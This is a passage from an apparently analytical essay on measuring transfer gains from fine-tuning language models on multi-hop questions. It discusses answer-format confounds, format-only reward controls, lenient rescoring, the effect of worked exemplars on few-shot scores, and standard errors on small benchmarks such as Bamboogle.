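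RTE is an extreme case because it has only two possible answers, and mT5 is an old model. But Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly in Lin and colleagues' puzzle experiments, at least until they varied the training prompts.

The direction of transfer may matter too. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its original training, and fine-tuned them on one task at a time. After fine-tuning on classification tasks, where the answer is a label, scores on writing tasks were on average 61.4% lower than without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on writing tasks, classification scores changed by only 0.3%. This suggests that training on StrategyQA and testing on HotpotQA is riskier than the reverse, but the comparison was uneven. For classification, Sun and Dredze took whichever label the model gave the highest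 probability, so it couldn't lose points by writing something other than a label. The original model also scored at about chance on those tasks, so its scores had little room to fall.

### Good answers that don't match the reference

Format specialisation is harder to see when both datasets require free text. Han and Gardent, for example, fine-tuned Flan-T5-large to split questions into sub-questions, training a separate version on each of three datasets and testing each version on all three. The table gives the percentage of splits that exactly match the reference, followed by SARI, a more lenient measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1.

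| Trained on | Tested on Break | Tested on MuSiQue | Tested on 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break | 18.5%, 0.81 | 0%, 0.54 | 0%, 0.57 |
| MuSiQue | 0%, 0.45 | 16.2%, 0.74 | 21.5%, 0.74 |
| 2Wiki | 0%, 0.43 | 1.1%, 0.49 | 87.4%, 0.99 |

The Break and MuSiQue versions still scored about 0.5 on each other's datasets for word overlap, measured with SARI. SARI depends on which words a split keeps from the original question, which it drops and which it adds, so a model can get part of the score by copying the right words from the question. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean the splits were half right. The MuSiQue version probably scored 21.5% on 2Wiki because some of the references in the two datasets have the same wording. Han and Gardent used templates to write sub-questions for both datasets where the originals were only database entries.

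Exact match is a poor measure here of how well a model splits questions. With a few exemplars, GPT-4o, a much stronger model, matched only 1.8% of Break's references and 0.7% of MuSiQue's. Han and Gardent then had Llama 3.1 8B answer the sub-questions in order and scored the final answer. On MuSiQue, GPT-4o's sub-questions led to an F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.59 for those of the fine-tuned Flan-T5, which had scored far higher on exact match.

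Testing whether the splits help a model reach the final answer can also reveal a real drop in performance. Han and Gardent fine-tuned two newer models on machine-written splits of Break questions and tested them on MuSiQue. Compared with the same models given only a few exemplars, F1 on the final answer rose slightly for Llama 3.1 8B (from 0.574 to 0.584) and fell for Qwen2.5-7B (from 0.580 to 0.506). Exact match was below 2% for both and would have hidden the difference. Format can still affect the F1 score, because the model that answers the sub-questions may handle Break's stilted commands less accurately than ordinary questions.

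### Rewarding only the format

To measure the effect of format, Kabra and colleagues trained models on format alone. They used the four small models from their experiments on invented facts. For 3,000 steps of RL, a model earned a reward of 1 for using the answer tags and 0 otherwise, whatever its answer was. The table shows F1 before and after this training, with standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02.

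| Model | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.02 → 0.43 | 0.14 → 0.30 | 0.04 → 0.20 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.36 → 0.38 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.13 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 → 0.64 | 0.64 → 0.67 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.48 → 0.47 | 0.66 → 0.48 | 0.27 → 0.26 |

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gained 41 points on HotpotQA from a reward that did not depend on whether its answers were correct. It could evidently answer many of the questions already, so its starting score of 0.02 is a very poor measure of its reasoning. A transfer gain measured from that score would come mostly from learning the answer format.

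Such a large effect seems unusual. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) cites an experiment by Shao and colleagues that rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for putting its answer in a box. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), a format-only reward raised 15 scores by 0.2 to 7.6 points.

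Kabra and colleagues argue that the other three models already used the tags, so all of their improvement after training on invented data must come from learning to combine facts. This is at least plausible for Qwen3-0.6B. The format-only reward added about 2 points on HotpotQA, while training on arithmetic problems added 12 and training on PhantomWiki added at least 20. It is doubtful for Qwen3-1.7B, where the format-only reward added about 5 points and the arithmetic problems added 7. With 500 test questions, the difference between 5 and 7 could easily be chance.

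The argument also leaves out the wording of the answer inside the tags, which is part of the format. Suppose the correct answer is "Paris" and the model writes "the city of Paris" between the tags. The extra words reduce F1 to 0.5, so a model that learns to write only "Paris" doubles its score on that question. Training can teach this by rewarding correct answers, but not by rewarding the tags. Rewarding correct answers could also teach a model to read long prompts better or to finish its reasoning within the length limit, neither of which is the ability to combine facts.

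Phi-4-mini-reasoning's F1 on 2Wiki fell by 18 points after the format-only control training, so the control did more than teach a format. If this training also damages a model, an unchanged score could combine a gain from learning the format with an equal loss from the damage.

*FrameThinker* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about long videos, suggests how the damage might happen. When a large part of the reward was for format, the model learned to answer straight away, even with a random guess, because each extra step risked a formatting error. Kabra and colleagues' control gives a model even less reason to think, since it rewards wrong answers as much as right ones. This explanation is only a guess for Phi, whose scores on HotpotQA and MuSiQue barely changed. Comparing the length of Phi's responses before and after training would be a simple check.

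Learning to use the tags explains little of the gain for Qwen3-0.6B. Better combining of facts probably explains some of the rest, especially as the model's responses contained more of the correct intermediate answers after training, but the evidence doesn't justify saying it explains all of the rest. A stricter control would reward short answers as well as tags, still without checking whether the answers are correct.

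### Scoring the same outputs twice

Researchers can also check this without new training by rescoring both models' saved outputs with a more lenient program. Lyu did this for models that other researchers had trained by RL on mathematics, to see whether the models had really improved at multiple-choice questions in other subjects.

RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 500 school science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark by 30.6 points when scored by a program that reads only answers in a box. The gain was 9.8 points when the same outputs were scored by Lyu's program, which also accepts sentences such as "The correct answer is B". The original model had often given the right letter in a sentence, and RL had taught it to use the box.

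Over four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three benchmarks, lenient scoring reduced the average gain from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the gain came from learning the answer format. The share was 79% when the prompt asked for a box, and 77% when other language models read a sample of the responses in place of Lyu's program. For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, it was about 2%. The original 32-billion-parameter model already used the box when asked, so RL could do little to improve its formatting.

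These percentages don't carry over directly to multi-hop questions. They also depend on the scoring program used to measure the original gain, and Lyu chose to use programs that look for a boxed answer first, on benchmarks where the programs' developers don't use them. The gain in the ARC-Challenge outputs was only 1.0 point when scored with a public program that also reads letters outside the box, mainly because it recognised some of the original model's answers that Lyu's program had missed. Even the 9.8 points were therefore partly due to answer format.

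Lenient scoring can also go wrong in other ways. In a trial with a Llama model, RL changed where the model put its answers, and Lyu's program, which didn't search those places, measured a loss of 19 points. In another trial, with a different prompt, the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave no readable answer in 45% of its outputs. Most of the gain that Lyu's program measured in that trial came from the trained model stating an answer at all, which lenient scoring can't distinguish from better reasoning. Lenient scoring also can't help when a model answers trivia questions with "True", because the output contains no other answer.

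Multi-hop questions are harder to score leniently because their answers aren't limited to a few letters. Song and colleagues accepted any output that contained the correct string, but this also rewards a model for mentioning several names. Chen, Li and colleagues used a language model as a judge, which avoids that problem if it judges well. Their trained model's leads were slightly larger under the judge than under exact match. Rescoring old outputs requires no new training, and it would be most useful where the starting score looks too low, as with the 7.9% that Goel and colleagues report for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HotpotQA. If a lenient program found correct answers in many more of its old outputs, much of the 36-point gain would disappear.

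### Giving every model the same practice

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) fine-tune every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it, rather than making the scoring more lenient.

One study compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same amount of computation in the original training, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. The study then fine-tuned all the models before testing them again, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other datasets for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both differences shrank to about half a point because the older models improved much more than the newer ones, which had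 probably seen similar tasks in their original training.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested models on the same questions in two formats. The usual method for ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, is to check which possible answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer and older models did about equally well with this method. When the answers were listed as lettered options and the models had to give a letter, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points, so they were mainly better at multiple choice. Practice on other multiple-choice questions reduced these leads to about one point.

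Lyu, Wang and Heckel (2026) later tried a similar control on models trained by RL. They used a short round of RL to adapt every model, including the starting models, to each benchmark's format and questions. The gap between the fine-tuned models and their starting models then largely disappeared.

The main weakness of this control is that practice teaches more than format. A model that works through 600,000 mathematics problems probably gets better at mathematics, which may be why an older model catches up. A multi-hop study could train the starting model and a MuSiQue-trained model on the same few thousand HotpotQA training questions, then compare them on HotpotQA. If the MuSiQue model kept its lead, format would be an unlikely explanation. If the lead vanished, the starting model might have lacked only the format, or it might have learned to combine facts during the practice. The extra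 training could also make the MuSiQue model forget some of what it had learned.

Practice may not remove small models' disadvantage either, because some formats are harder as well as less familiar. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) used analogies to test copies of OLMo 7B saved at different points in its original training. Earlier in training, the model did better when it only had to choose between given answers than when it had to produce one. A small model might therefore be able to combine two facts but struggle to do so while writing a long response in the required form.

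Single-hop questions would be better practice material than HotpotQA's own training questions. If they came with similar paragraphs and required the same tags and equally short answers, both models could learn the format without practice in combining facts. A lead that remained after this practice could still come from better reading or searching, but probably not from the answer format.

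## What changes when the test prompt contains one worked example?

One worked example in the test prompt can shrink a transfer gain, remove it or turn it into a loss. The example shows both the starting model and the fine-tuned model what kind of answer the test expects, without any training. But it also reveals other things about the test, and it may help the starting model much more than the fine-tuned one.

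### Three prompts for one question

Suppose a model fine-tuned on HotpotQA has to answer StrategyQA's "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" from memory. The table shows three possible prompts. The worked examples are invented in the style of each dataset.

| Prompt | Solved example before the question | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplar | None | How well the model does when it has only the instructions and the question |
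| Source-dataset exemplar (HotpotQA) | Did Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant play for more NBA teams? Jordan played for two and Bryant for one. The answer is Michael Jordan. | How well the model does when the example resembles its fine-tuning data but has the wrong type of answer |
| Target-dataset exemplar (StrategyQA) | Did Mozart own a telephone? Mozart died in 1791, and the telephone dates from 1876. The answer is no. | How well the model does after seeing one solved question of the new kind |

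A model can learn the answer format from the Mozart exemplar, since the answer comes at the end, after a fixed phrase. It can also learn the answer type, which is "yes" or "no" rather than a name. The exemplar's reasoning is one short sentence, so a model that normally writes several paragraphs may write much less.

The exemplar's topic also matters. The question about Mozart and the telephone is so similar to the one about Aristotle and the laptop that the exemplar gives away the method, which is to compare a person's lifetime with the date of an invention. StrategyQA's questions are meant to be hard because they deliberately leave out the reasoning steps, so revealing the method reduces the intended difficulty. Both answers are also "no", so a model that copied the exemplar's answer would be right.

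The Jordan exemplar shows none of this. Its chain of thought is about the right length, but the exemplar suggests that the answer should be a name. A model trained on HotpotQA already tends to answer with names, and the exemplar may strengthen that tendency.

Finally, a worked example changes how closely the test prompt resembles the fine-tuning prompts. If the training prompts contained no worked examples, adding one makes the test prompt less like them, even if the example comes from the source dataset. Kabra and colleagues, however, put the same three worked examples in every training prompt, so for their models a test prompt without examples would differ from the training format.

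The zero-shot prompt contains the least information about the target dataset, but its score depends partly on how well the model guesses the expected format. With a worked example from the target dataset, the model has to guess much less, but the dataset is no longer completely new to it. A worked example from the source dataset serves mainly as a control. If both examples change the score by the same amount, the cause is probably the presence of a worked example and not anything specific to the target dataset.

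### How a gain of 24 points becomes 3, or a loss of 7

The following scores are invented. They are percentages of correct answers on a target dataset, with no exemplar and with one.

| Model | Zero-shot | One-shot | Effect of the exemplar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20 | 42 | +22 |
| Fine-tuned model | 44 | 45 | +1 |
| Transfer gain | +24 | +3 | −21 |

The transfer gain is 24 points without an exemplar and 3 points with one. The difference between the two gains is called the interaction:

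interaction = one-shot gain − zero-shot gain = (45 − 42) − (44 − 20) = −21

The exemplar's effect on the fine-tuned model minus its effect on the starting model gives the same number, 1 − 22 = −21. If the exemplar helped both models equally, this interaction would be zero and the transfer gain would be the same with or without the exemplar.

Now suppose the worked example interferes with the fine-tuned model's performance, and its one-shot score is 35 instead of 45. The one-shot gain becomes 35 − 42 = −7, and the interaction becomes −7 − 24 = −31. Two research teams could then both measure correctly and still disagree, because the one testing zero-shot would find that fine-tuning helped a lot and the one testing one-shot would find that it did harm.

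It is tempting to ask which prompt gives the true effect of fine-tuning, but neither does. At least two quite different explanations fit the four scores in the table:

- Fine-tuning taught only the format. Both models work out 50 of every 100 answers correctly. The scoring program accepts 20 of the starting model's answers, or 42 once it has seen an exemplar, and 44 or 45 of the fine-tuned model's. The zero-shot gain of 24 is then very misleading.
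- Fine-tuning taught the model to combine facts. The scoring program accepts every correct answer. The starting model can combine the facts in 20 questions on its own, and in 42 after an exemplar has shown it how. The fine-tuned model no longer needs to be shown. The gain of 24 is real, and the one-shot test hides most of it by giving the starting model the same help.

All four scores are more useful than two because they at least show that the prompt matters. A researcher would have to read the outputs or rescore them more leniently to choose between the explanations.

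A third comparison uses each model's best prompt. If the exemplar lowers the fine-tuned model's score to 35, its best prompt is the zero-shot one, and its lead over the base model with one exemplar is 44 − 42 = 2 points. This comparison is useful for choosing a model when the user can write any prompt. The difference isn't a transfer gain, because both the training and the prompt differ, as they did when Li and colleagues compared their model, tested zero-shot, with Vicuna, given five exemplars.

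### Gains that depend on the number of exemplars

Some real models show the same pattern. In *GPT-Fathom*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested several older OpenAI models with different numbers of in-context examples, including the base model code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI made from it by supervised fine-tuning.

| Test | Exemplars | Before SFT | After SFT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
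| HellaSwag | 0 | 39.2% | 53.3% | +14.1 |
| HellaSwag | 1 | 56.4% | 64.9% | +8.5 |
| HellaSwag | 10 | 73.4% | 66.4% | −7.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0 | 78.0% | 72.4% | −5.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1 | 81.7% | 75.7% | −6.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5 | 84.6% | 79.3% | −5.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 85.3% | 79.8% | −5.5 |

On HellaSwag, one exemplar reduced the gain from SFT by 5.6 points, and ten exemplars turned it into a loss. On ARC-Challenge, the number of exemplars barely changed the gain, although more exemplars raised both models' scores. An effect of exemplars on the gain for one dataset may therefore not appear on another. OpenAI's SFT was also meant to teach general instruction following, so these numbers don't show how much exemplars would change the gain after fine-tuning on a single multi-hop dataset.

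In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) found that switching from a zero-shot prompt to a chain-of-thought prompt with exemplars reversed the ranking of two newer models. They tested models on 238 questions from each of four benchmarks and averaged the scores, giving mathematics most of the weight. Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored 0.776 zero-shot, and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B scored 0.751. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the larger model fell to 0.699 and the smaller one rose to 0.758.

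The exemplars were only part of the reason the larger model did worse. It was already behind, at 0.724 against 0.742, when the prompt asked for a chain of thought but contained no exemplars. Adding exemplars widened the gap from about 2 points to 6. They also lowered the larger model's accuracy on GSM8K from 78.2% to 68.1% but raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 40.3% to 68.1%. The smaller of these differences could be chance.

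### Do exemplars teach anything besides the format?

If the worked example only shows the model the answer format, the one-shot gain should measure the improvement in reasoning better than the zero-shot gain does. But if the example also helps the starting model reason, the one-shot gain will understate how much fine-tuning improved reasoning.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested text-davinci-002 on arithmetic problems using exemplars from CommonsenseQA, an unrelated dataset of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The test problems from AQUA-RAT are also multiple choice, while those from MultiArith require a number. Each prompt with exemplars had several, all with written reasoning.

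| Prompt | AQUA-RAT | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 22.4% | 17.7% |
| CommonsenseQA exemplars | 31.9% | 27.0% |
| No exemplars, but "Let's think step by step" | 33.5% | 78.7% |
| Arithmetic exemplars | 39.0% | 88.2% |

Kojima and colleagues conclude that models use exemplars mostly to infer the format, because CommonsenseQA exemplars helped more when the answer type matched. In points, the gains were about equal: 9.5 on AQUA-RAT, where the answer type matched, and 9.3 on MultiArith, where it didn't. The difference appears only when these gains are compared with those from arithmetic exemplars. CommonsenseQA exemplars achieved 57% of that improvement on AQUA-RAT and only 13% on MultiArith. This is suggestive, but there are only two datasets, and they differ in more than answer type.

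On MultiArith, a five-word instruction was enough to bring the model's score to 78.7%, so it could solve most of the problems. With CommonsenseQA exemplars, which also showed step-by-step reasoning, it scored 52 points lower. An exemplar with the wrong answer type can therefore make a starting model score far below its ability, which would inflate the transfer gain of any model that learned to ignore the exemplar. HotpotQA exemplars are probably fairly safe for a test on MuSiQue, where the answers are also short spans, but risky for StrategyQA.

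Changing the phrase that draws out the final answer can also correct a poor starting score, without any exemplar. Kojima and colleagues tested two such phrases on StrategyQA zero-shot. The model scored 12.7% with a phrase written for the dataset's answer format and 54.3% with the plain phrase "The answer is". Random guessing should get about half of yes/no questions right, so the lower score almost certainly reflects missing or unreadable answers. A transfer gain measured from 12.7% would be about 42 points larger than one measured from 54.3%, purely because of the phrase.

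Newer models seem to learn even less from exemplars. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on all 1,319 test problems of GSM8K and 5,000 problems from MATH. Eight exemplars raised the GSM8K scores when the scoring program took the last number in each response as the answer. But the prompt told the models to put the answer in a box, and responses modelled on the exemplars suited the program better. When Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the box, the zero-shot scores were higher than the scores with exemplars.

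They also replaced the exemplars' content with "xxx" in stages, using the original scoring. They replaced the questions first, then the reasoning as well, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is". Scores fell at each stage. Exemplars that kept only the closing phrase still helped, probably because it led the models to end their responses in a form that the program could read. Without that phrase, scores returned to the zero-shot level.

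Some weaker models did learn more than the format. With the corrected scoring, exemplars still clearly helped LLaMA3.2-1B and two older models with 7 billion parameters, but not LLaMA3.2-3B or Qwen2.5-1.5B. This could affect transfer tests on small models. If fine-tuning makes a weak model good enough not to need exemplars, an exemplar will help the starting model's reasoning but not the fine-tuned model's. The gain from fine-tuning will then be smaller one-shot than zero-shot even with perfect scoring, as in the second explanation of the invented scores. Cheng and colleagues studied only mathematics, so exemplars may be more useful for questions like StrategyQA's, where the steps are less obvious.

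Exemplars can also fail to teach the format. Manik and Wang found that Phi-4-Reasoning, a model trained to write long chains of thought, scored 4.2% on GSM8K zero-shot and 2.1% with exemplars. The scoring program found no answer in 96% of the zero-shot responses and 98% of the responses with exemplars. When they searched the full responses more leniently, they found correct answers in 45% and 51%, respectively. Responses were limited to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), and the model mostly kept to its long style whatever the exemplars looked like. It is therefore still necessary to check how many answers the program can read when the prompt contains an exemplar.

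### How fine-tuning can spoil the use of exemplars

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's ability to use worked examples in its prompt. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*. They had a much larger model write 40 solutions to each of about 7,000 GSM8K training problems and kept the roughly 130,000 solutions with correct answers. They then fine-tuned FlanT5, an open model already trained to follow instructions, on these solutions.

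In one comparison, two copies of the 3-billion-parameter version were trained on GSM8K, one with four worked examples before every question and the other with none. Both were then tested on other GSM8K problems, with and without examples in the prompt. The copy trained with examples improved under both kinds of prompt. The copy trained without them improved when the prompt had no examples, but gradually lost its ability to use examples. This happened on the source dataset itself, so a low few-shot score on a target dataset doesn't necessarily mean that the model's reasoning failed to transfer.

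In Fu and colleagues' main experiment, some training prompts included in-context examples and others did not. The 11-billion-parameter FlanT5-XXL improved from 16.1% to 27.1% on GSM8K and from 51.7% to 63.0% on MultiArith. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks on subjects such as dates and cause and effect, its accuracy fell from 41.8% to 0.0% with chain-of-thought prompts and from 47.4% to 19.6% with prompts that asked only for the answer.

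Guessing should score well above zero on BIG-Bench Hard, because many of its tasks offer only a few possible answers. The model had probably stopped giving readable answers to these prompts, much as mT5 answered trivia questions with "True" after training on true/false data. The loss was 42 points under one prompt and 28 under the other, so the measured effect still depended heavily on the prompt. The training data included exemplars, so the loss can't have come from training only on zero-shot prompts. But those exemplars were all GSM8K problems, and the model may have learned to expect arithmetic.

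In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) prove that zero-shot fine-tuning can make exemplars harmful even when the answer format never changes. Their model has a single layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism language models use to combine information from different parts of a prompt. A question is a list of d numbers, x. The correct answer is θ·x plus random noise, where θ is a list of d weights that defines the task. An exemplar is another list, x₁, with its answer, y₁.

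The original training covers many tasks, with many exemplars for each. Without exemplars, the model can't tell which task it faces, so it always answers zero, the average over all tasks. With enough exemplars, it works out θ and makes almost no error beyond the noise. Lee and colleagues then fine-tune it on one task, θ₀, without exemplars. If all the attention parameters can change, the model learns to answer θ₀·x, which is the best possible answer. When the prompt contains one exemplar, however, the same parameters give

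answer = ½ × (θ₀·x + θ₀·x₁ + y₁/w)

where w is a positive number that the fine-tuning doesn't determine. The correct answer, θ₀·x, now has only half its proper weight, and the rest comes from an exemplar whose numbers have nothing to do with the test question. With n exemplars, the weight of the correct answer falls to 1/(n + 1). The model has learned the task perfectly, but it mixes the exemplars into its answer.

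The table shows the average squared error on the fine-tuning task when d is 5, the noise has a variance of 0.1, and the correct answers without noise have a variance of 1.

| Training | No exemplars | Very many exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuning all attention parameters | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Fine-tuning only the value matrix | 0.32 | 0.11 |

In this case, a single worked example raises the fully fine-tuned model's error from 0.10 to more than 0.60 for any value of w. With very many examples, the model does no better than one that always answers zero. Error rises much less when fine-tuning changes only the value matrix, which controls what information the attention layer passes on, not which parts of the prompt it draws on.

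The original model also has trouble with a single example. One example isn't enough to determine five weights, and Lee and colleagues show that, without noise, giving the model anywhere from 1 to d − 2 examples produces a larger error than giving it none. A one-shot test can therefore put either model at a disadvantage.

They checked some of these predictions on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Fine-tuning all its attention parameters on zero-shot humanities questions from MMLU improved the model's zero-shot accuracy on humanities but reduced its accuracy with seven examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning only the value matrix improved zero-shot accuracy by a similar amount without reducing seven-shot accuracy. When they also trained the model with examples in the prompt, its seven-shot accuracy rose on humanities but fell on science and mathematics. Training with examples from the source dataset may therefore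 not help a model use examples from a target dataset.

The theory's setting is very different from a model that reads ten paragraphs and writes out its reasoning, but it shows that a fine-tuned model can score lower than its starting model on a few-shot test without having forgotten anything about the task. The fall from 44 to 35 in the invented example could have the same cause.

### When a very similar exemplar does harm

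In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that, for models that write long reasoning before they answer, a worked example helps least when it closely resembles the test question. They tested three Qwen3 models and two models trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. For each test question, they searched 114,000 solved problems for the most similar ones and put these in the prompt, along with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

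One worked example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and by 1% to 5% on GPQA-Diamond. Three examples lowered it by up to 35% on AIME 2025 and by 4% to 8% on GPQA-Diamond. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the sizes of the losses on it are uncertain, but all five models did worse on both tests. These included two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, even though the examples were in the same style as those solutions. An example from the source dataset may therefore not help a fine-tuned model, even if its style perfectly matches the training data.

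Wang, Liang and colleagues describe two kinds of mistake. In one, the model treats the test question as if it were the exemplar. One exemplar used the digits 1 to 8 to make two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and its solution split the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The test question used the same digits but was about divisibility by 22. The model copied the equal sums and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. That guarantees divisibility by 11, but 22 also requires an even last digit, which the model left out. In the other, the model fails to adapt a useful method. One exemplar listed every pair of neighbours to keep certain neighbours apart. The test question ruled out only three chosen chairs in a row, but the model ruled out any two adjacent ones.

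They also tried removing the exemplar after the model had written its reasoning, so that it gave its final answer with only the question and that reasoning in the prompt. In the two models they tested, this worked better than an ordinary one-shot prompt but worse than using no exemplar at all. The exemplar evidently hurt the model's choice of final answer, and probably its reasoning too.

A worked example could make multi-hop questions easier or harder. Suppose the example asks where the director of one film was born, and the test question asks where the director of another film died. A model could easily copy the steps too closely and give the place of birth. In 2Wiki, however, templates produce many questions that differ only in the names they mention. If the example came from the same template as the test question, copying its steps would be correct and would make the test much easier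 for both models.

### The choice of exemplar

One-shot scores also vary with the choice of exemplar, because the prompt has no other exemplars to balance out its peculiarities. With several exemplars, the variation can be small. Kojima and colleagues split eight arithmetic exemplars into two sets of four, and text-davinci-002 scored 89.2% on MultiArith with one set and 90.5% with the other.

A single StrategyQA exemplar has the answer "yes" or "no", so if a model tends to repeat the answer it has just seen, its score will depend on which exemplar the researcher chose. Manik and Wang guarded against this risk by spreading the correct answers in their TruthfulQA exemplars evenly over the letters A to D. A one-shot test could do something similar by using a "yes" exemplar for half the questions and a "no" exemplar for the other half.

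Even the labels around the exemplar can affect the score. Zheng and colleagues tested models on TriviaQA with one exemplar in two layouts. The first put the word "Answer" before each answer, and the second marked questions with "Q" and answers with "A". Switching from the first layout to the second lowered Llama 2-70B's score from 74.0% to 55.5%, but LLaMA-65B's only from 75.4% to 73.4%. The gap between the two models therefore grew from 1.4 to 17.9 points.

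Exemplars can also change many individual answers while barely changing the overall score. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, LLaMA3.1-8B got 183 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems wrong zero-shot and 182 wrong with eight exemplars. Adding the exemplars corrected 92 answers and spoiled 91 others. Any small change to the prompt might have had a similar effect, which could be checked using a control prompt with an irrelevant change of wording.

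The simplest precaution is to use the same exemplars for the trained and untrained models. *EffiReason-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that shorten reasoning, uses fixed lists of 1, 4, 8 and 12 exemplars for each dataset, repeated word for word for both models. It also includes a test with exemplars from a different kind of dataset. Using the same exemplars makes the comparison fair for those exemplars. To check whether the result holds for others, a researcher would have to repeat the one-shot test with perhaps five or ten different exemplars and report how much the transfer gain varies.

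### Should a transfer test include an exemplar?

The main argument for including a worked example is that it makes models easier to compare. Zheng and colleagues use one in most of their tests because base models follow instructions poorly, and they observed that one example is enough for the stronger base models to adopt the required format. One example also provides much of the benefit of a longer prompt. GPT-4 scored 94.9% on ARC-Challenge with one example and 95.6% with 25.

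The argument against including a worked example from the target dataset is that it reveals part of what the test is meant to measure. It may also disadvantage a model fine-tuned without worked examples in its prompts, for reasons unrelated to reasoning ability. If people will use the fine-tuned model without worked examples, the zero-shot score is also closer to the performance they will get.

Neither argument justifies using only one kind of prompt. Testing both models with both kinds takes only two more runs on the target dataset and shows whether the conclusion depends on the prompt. However, the interaction is harder to measure precisely than either gain because it combines the chance errors of four scores.

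A single-hop worked example would avoid some of the problems, for the same reason that single-hop questions make good practice material. For StrategyQA, the example could be "Is Paris in France?", answered with the answer type and tags the test requires.

This wouldn't prevent an exemplar from lowering the fine-tuned model's score, but the researcher can easily check for that by testing the model on unused questions from the source dataset, with and without an exemplar from that dataset. If the exemplar lowers the score from, say, 70 to 60 even on the kind of questions the model was trained on, a similar drop on the target dataset would be poor evidence that the training failed to transfer.

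## How large a difference can a small test set detect?

With Bamboogle's 125 questions, researchers can reliably detect a difference between two models only if it is about 11 points or more. With 500 questions, the limit is about 6 points. Both figures assume that the two models answer the same questions and disagree on a fifth of them. If the models answer different questions, the limits rise to about 17 and 9 points. Papers on multi-hop fine-tuning report many differences smaller than these limits.

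### The chance error in one score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a very large pool of similar questions that the test's writers could have asked. A model has a true accuracy p on the whole pool, and its score on the sample differs from p by chance.

If each question scores 1 or 0, the variance of that score (its average squared distance from the mean) is

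p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is the square root of the result:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 40% accuracy, the standard error is 4.4 points for 125 questions and 2.2 points for 500, because halving it requires four times as many questions. About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so the usual 95% interval extends 8.6 points either way for 125 questions and 4.3 for 500.

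### Bamboogle and HotpotQA

The difference between two scores contains the chance errors of both. If the models answer separate sets of questions, its standard error is

standard error of the difference = √(first standard error² + second standard error²)

For two models near 40% accuracy on 125 questions each, the standard error of the difference is 6.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 12 points either side of the measured difference. The difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if this interval excludes zero.

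Chen, Li and colleagues' model scored 42.4% on Bamboogle after training on MuSiQue, and the best prompting method with the untrained model scored 24.8%. The interval for this 17.6-point lead runs from 6 to 29 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the lead, but its size is very uncertain. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the trained model scored 50.4% and ReARTeR 43.8%. That interval runs from −6 to 19 points, so ReARTeR could be the better method. (No whole number of correct answers out of 125 gives 43.8%, so this score is probably an average over several runs or comes from a different set of questions.)

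The two teams' 7-billion-parameter models, one trained on MuSiQue and the other on HotpotQA and 2Wiki, later tied on Bamboogle at 54.4% each. The tie is weak evidence that the two training choices work equally well. The interval for the difference extends 12 points either way, so one model could still be much better than the other.

Kabra and colleagues report standard errors of about 2 points for their 500-question HotpotQA tests. Because F1 gives partial credit, the standard error has to be calculated from the actual spread of scores across questions. Using p(1 − p) instead slightly overstates the error. Miller identifies this mistake in the Llama 3 technical report.

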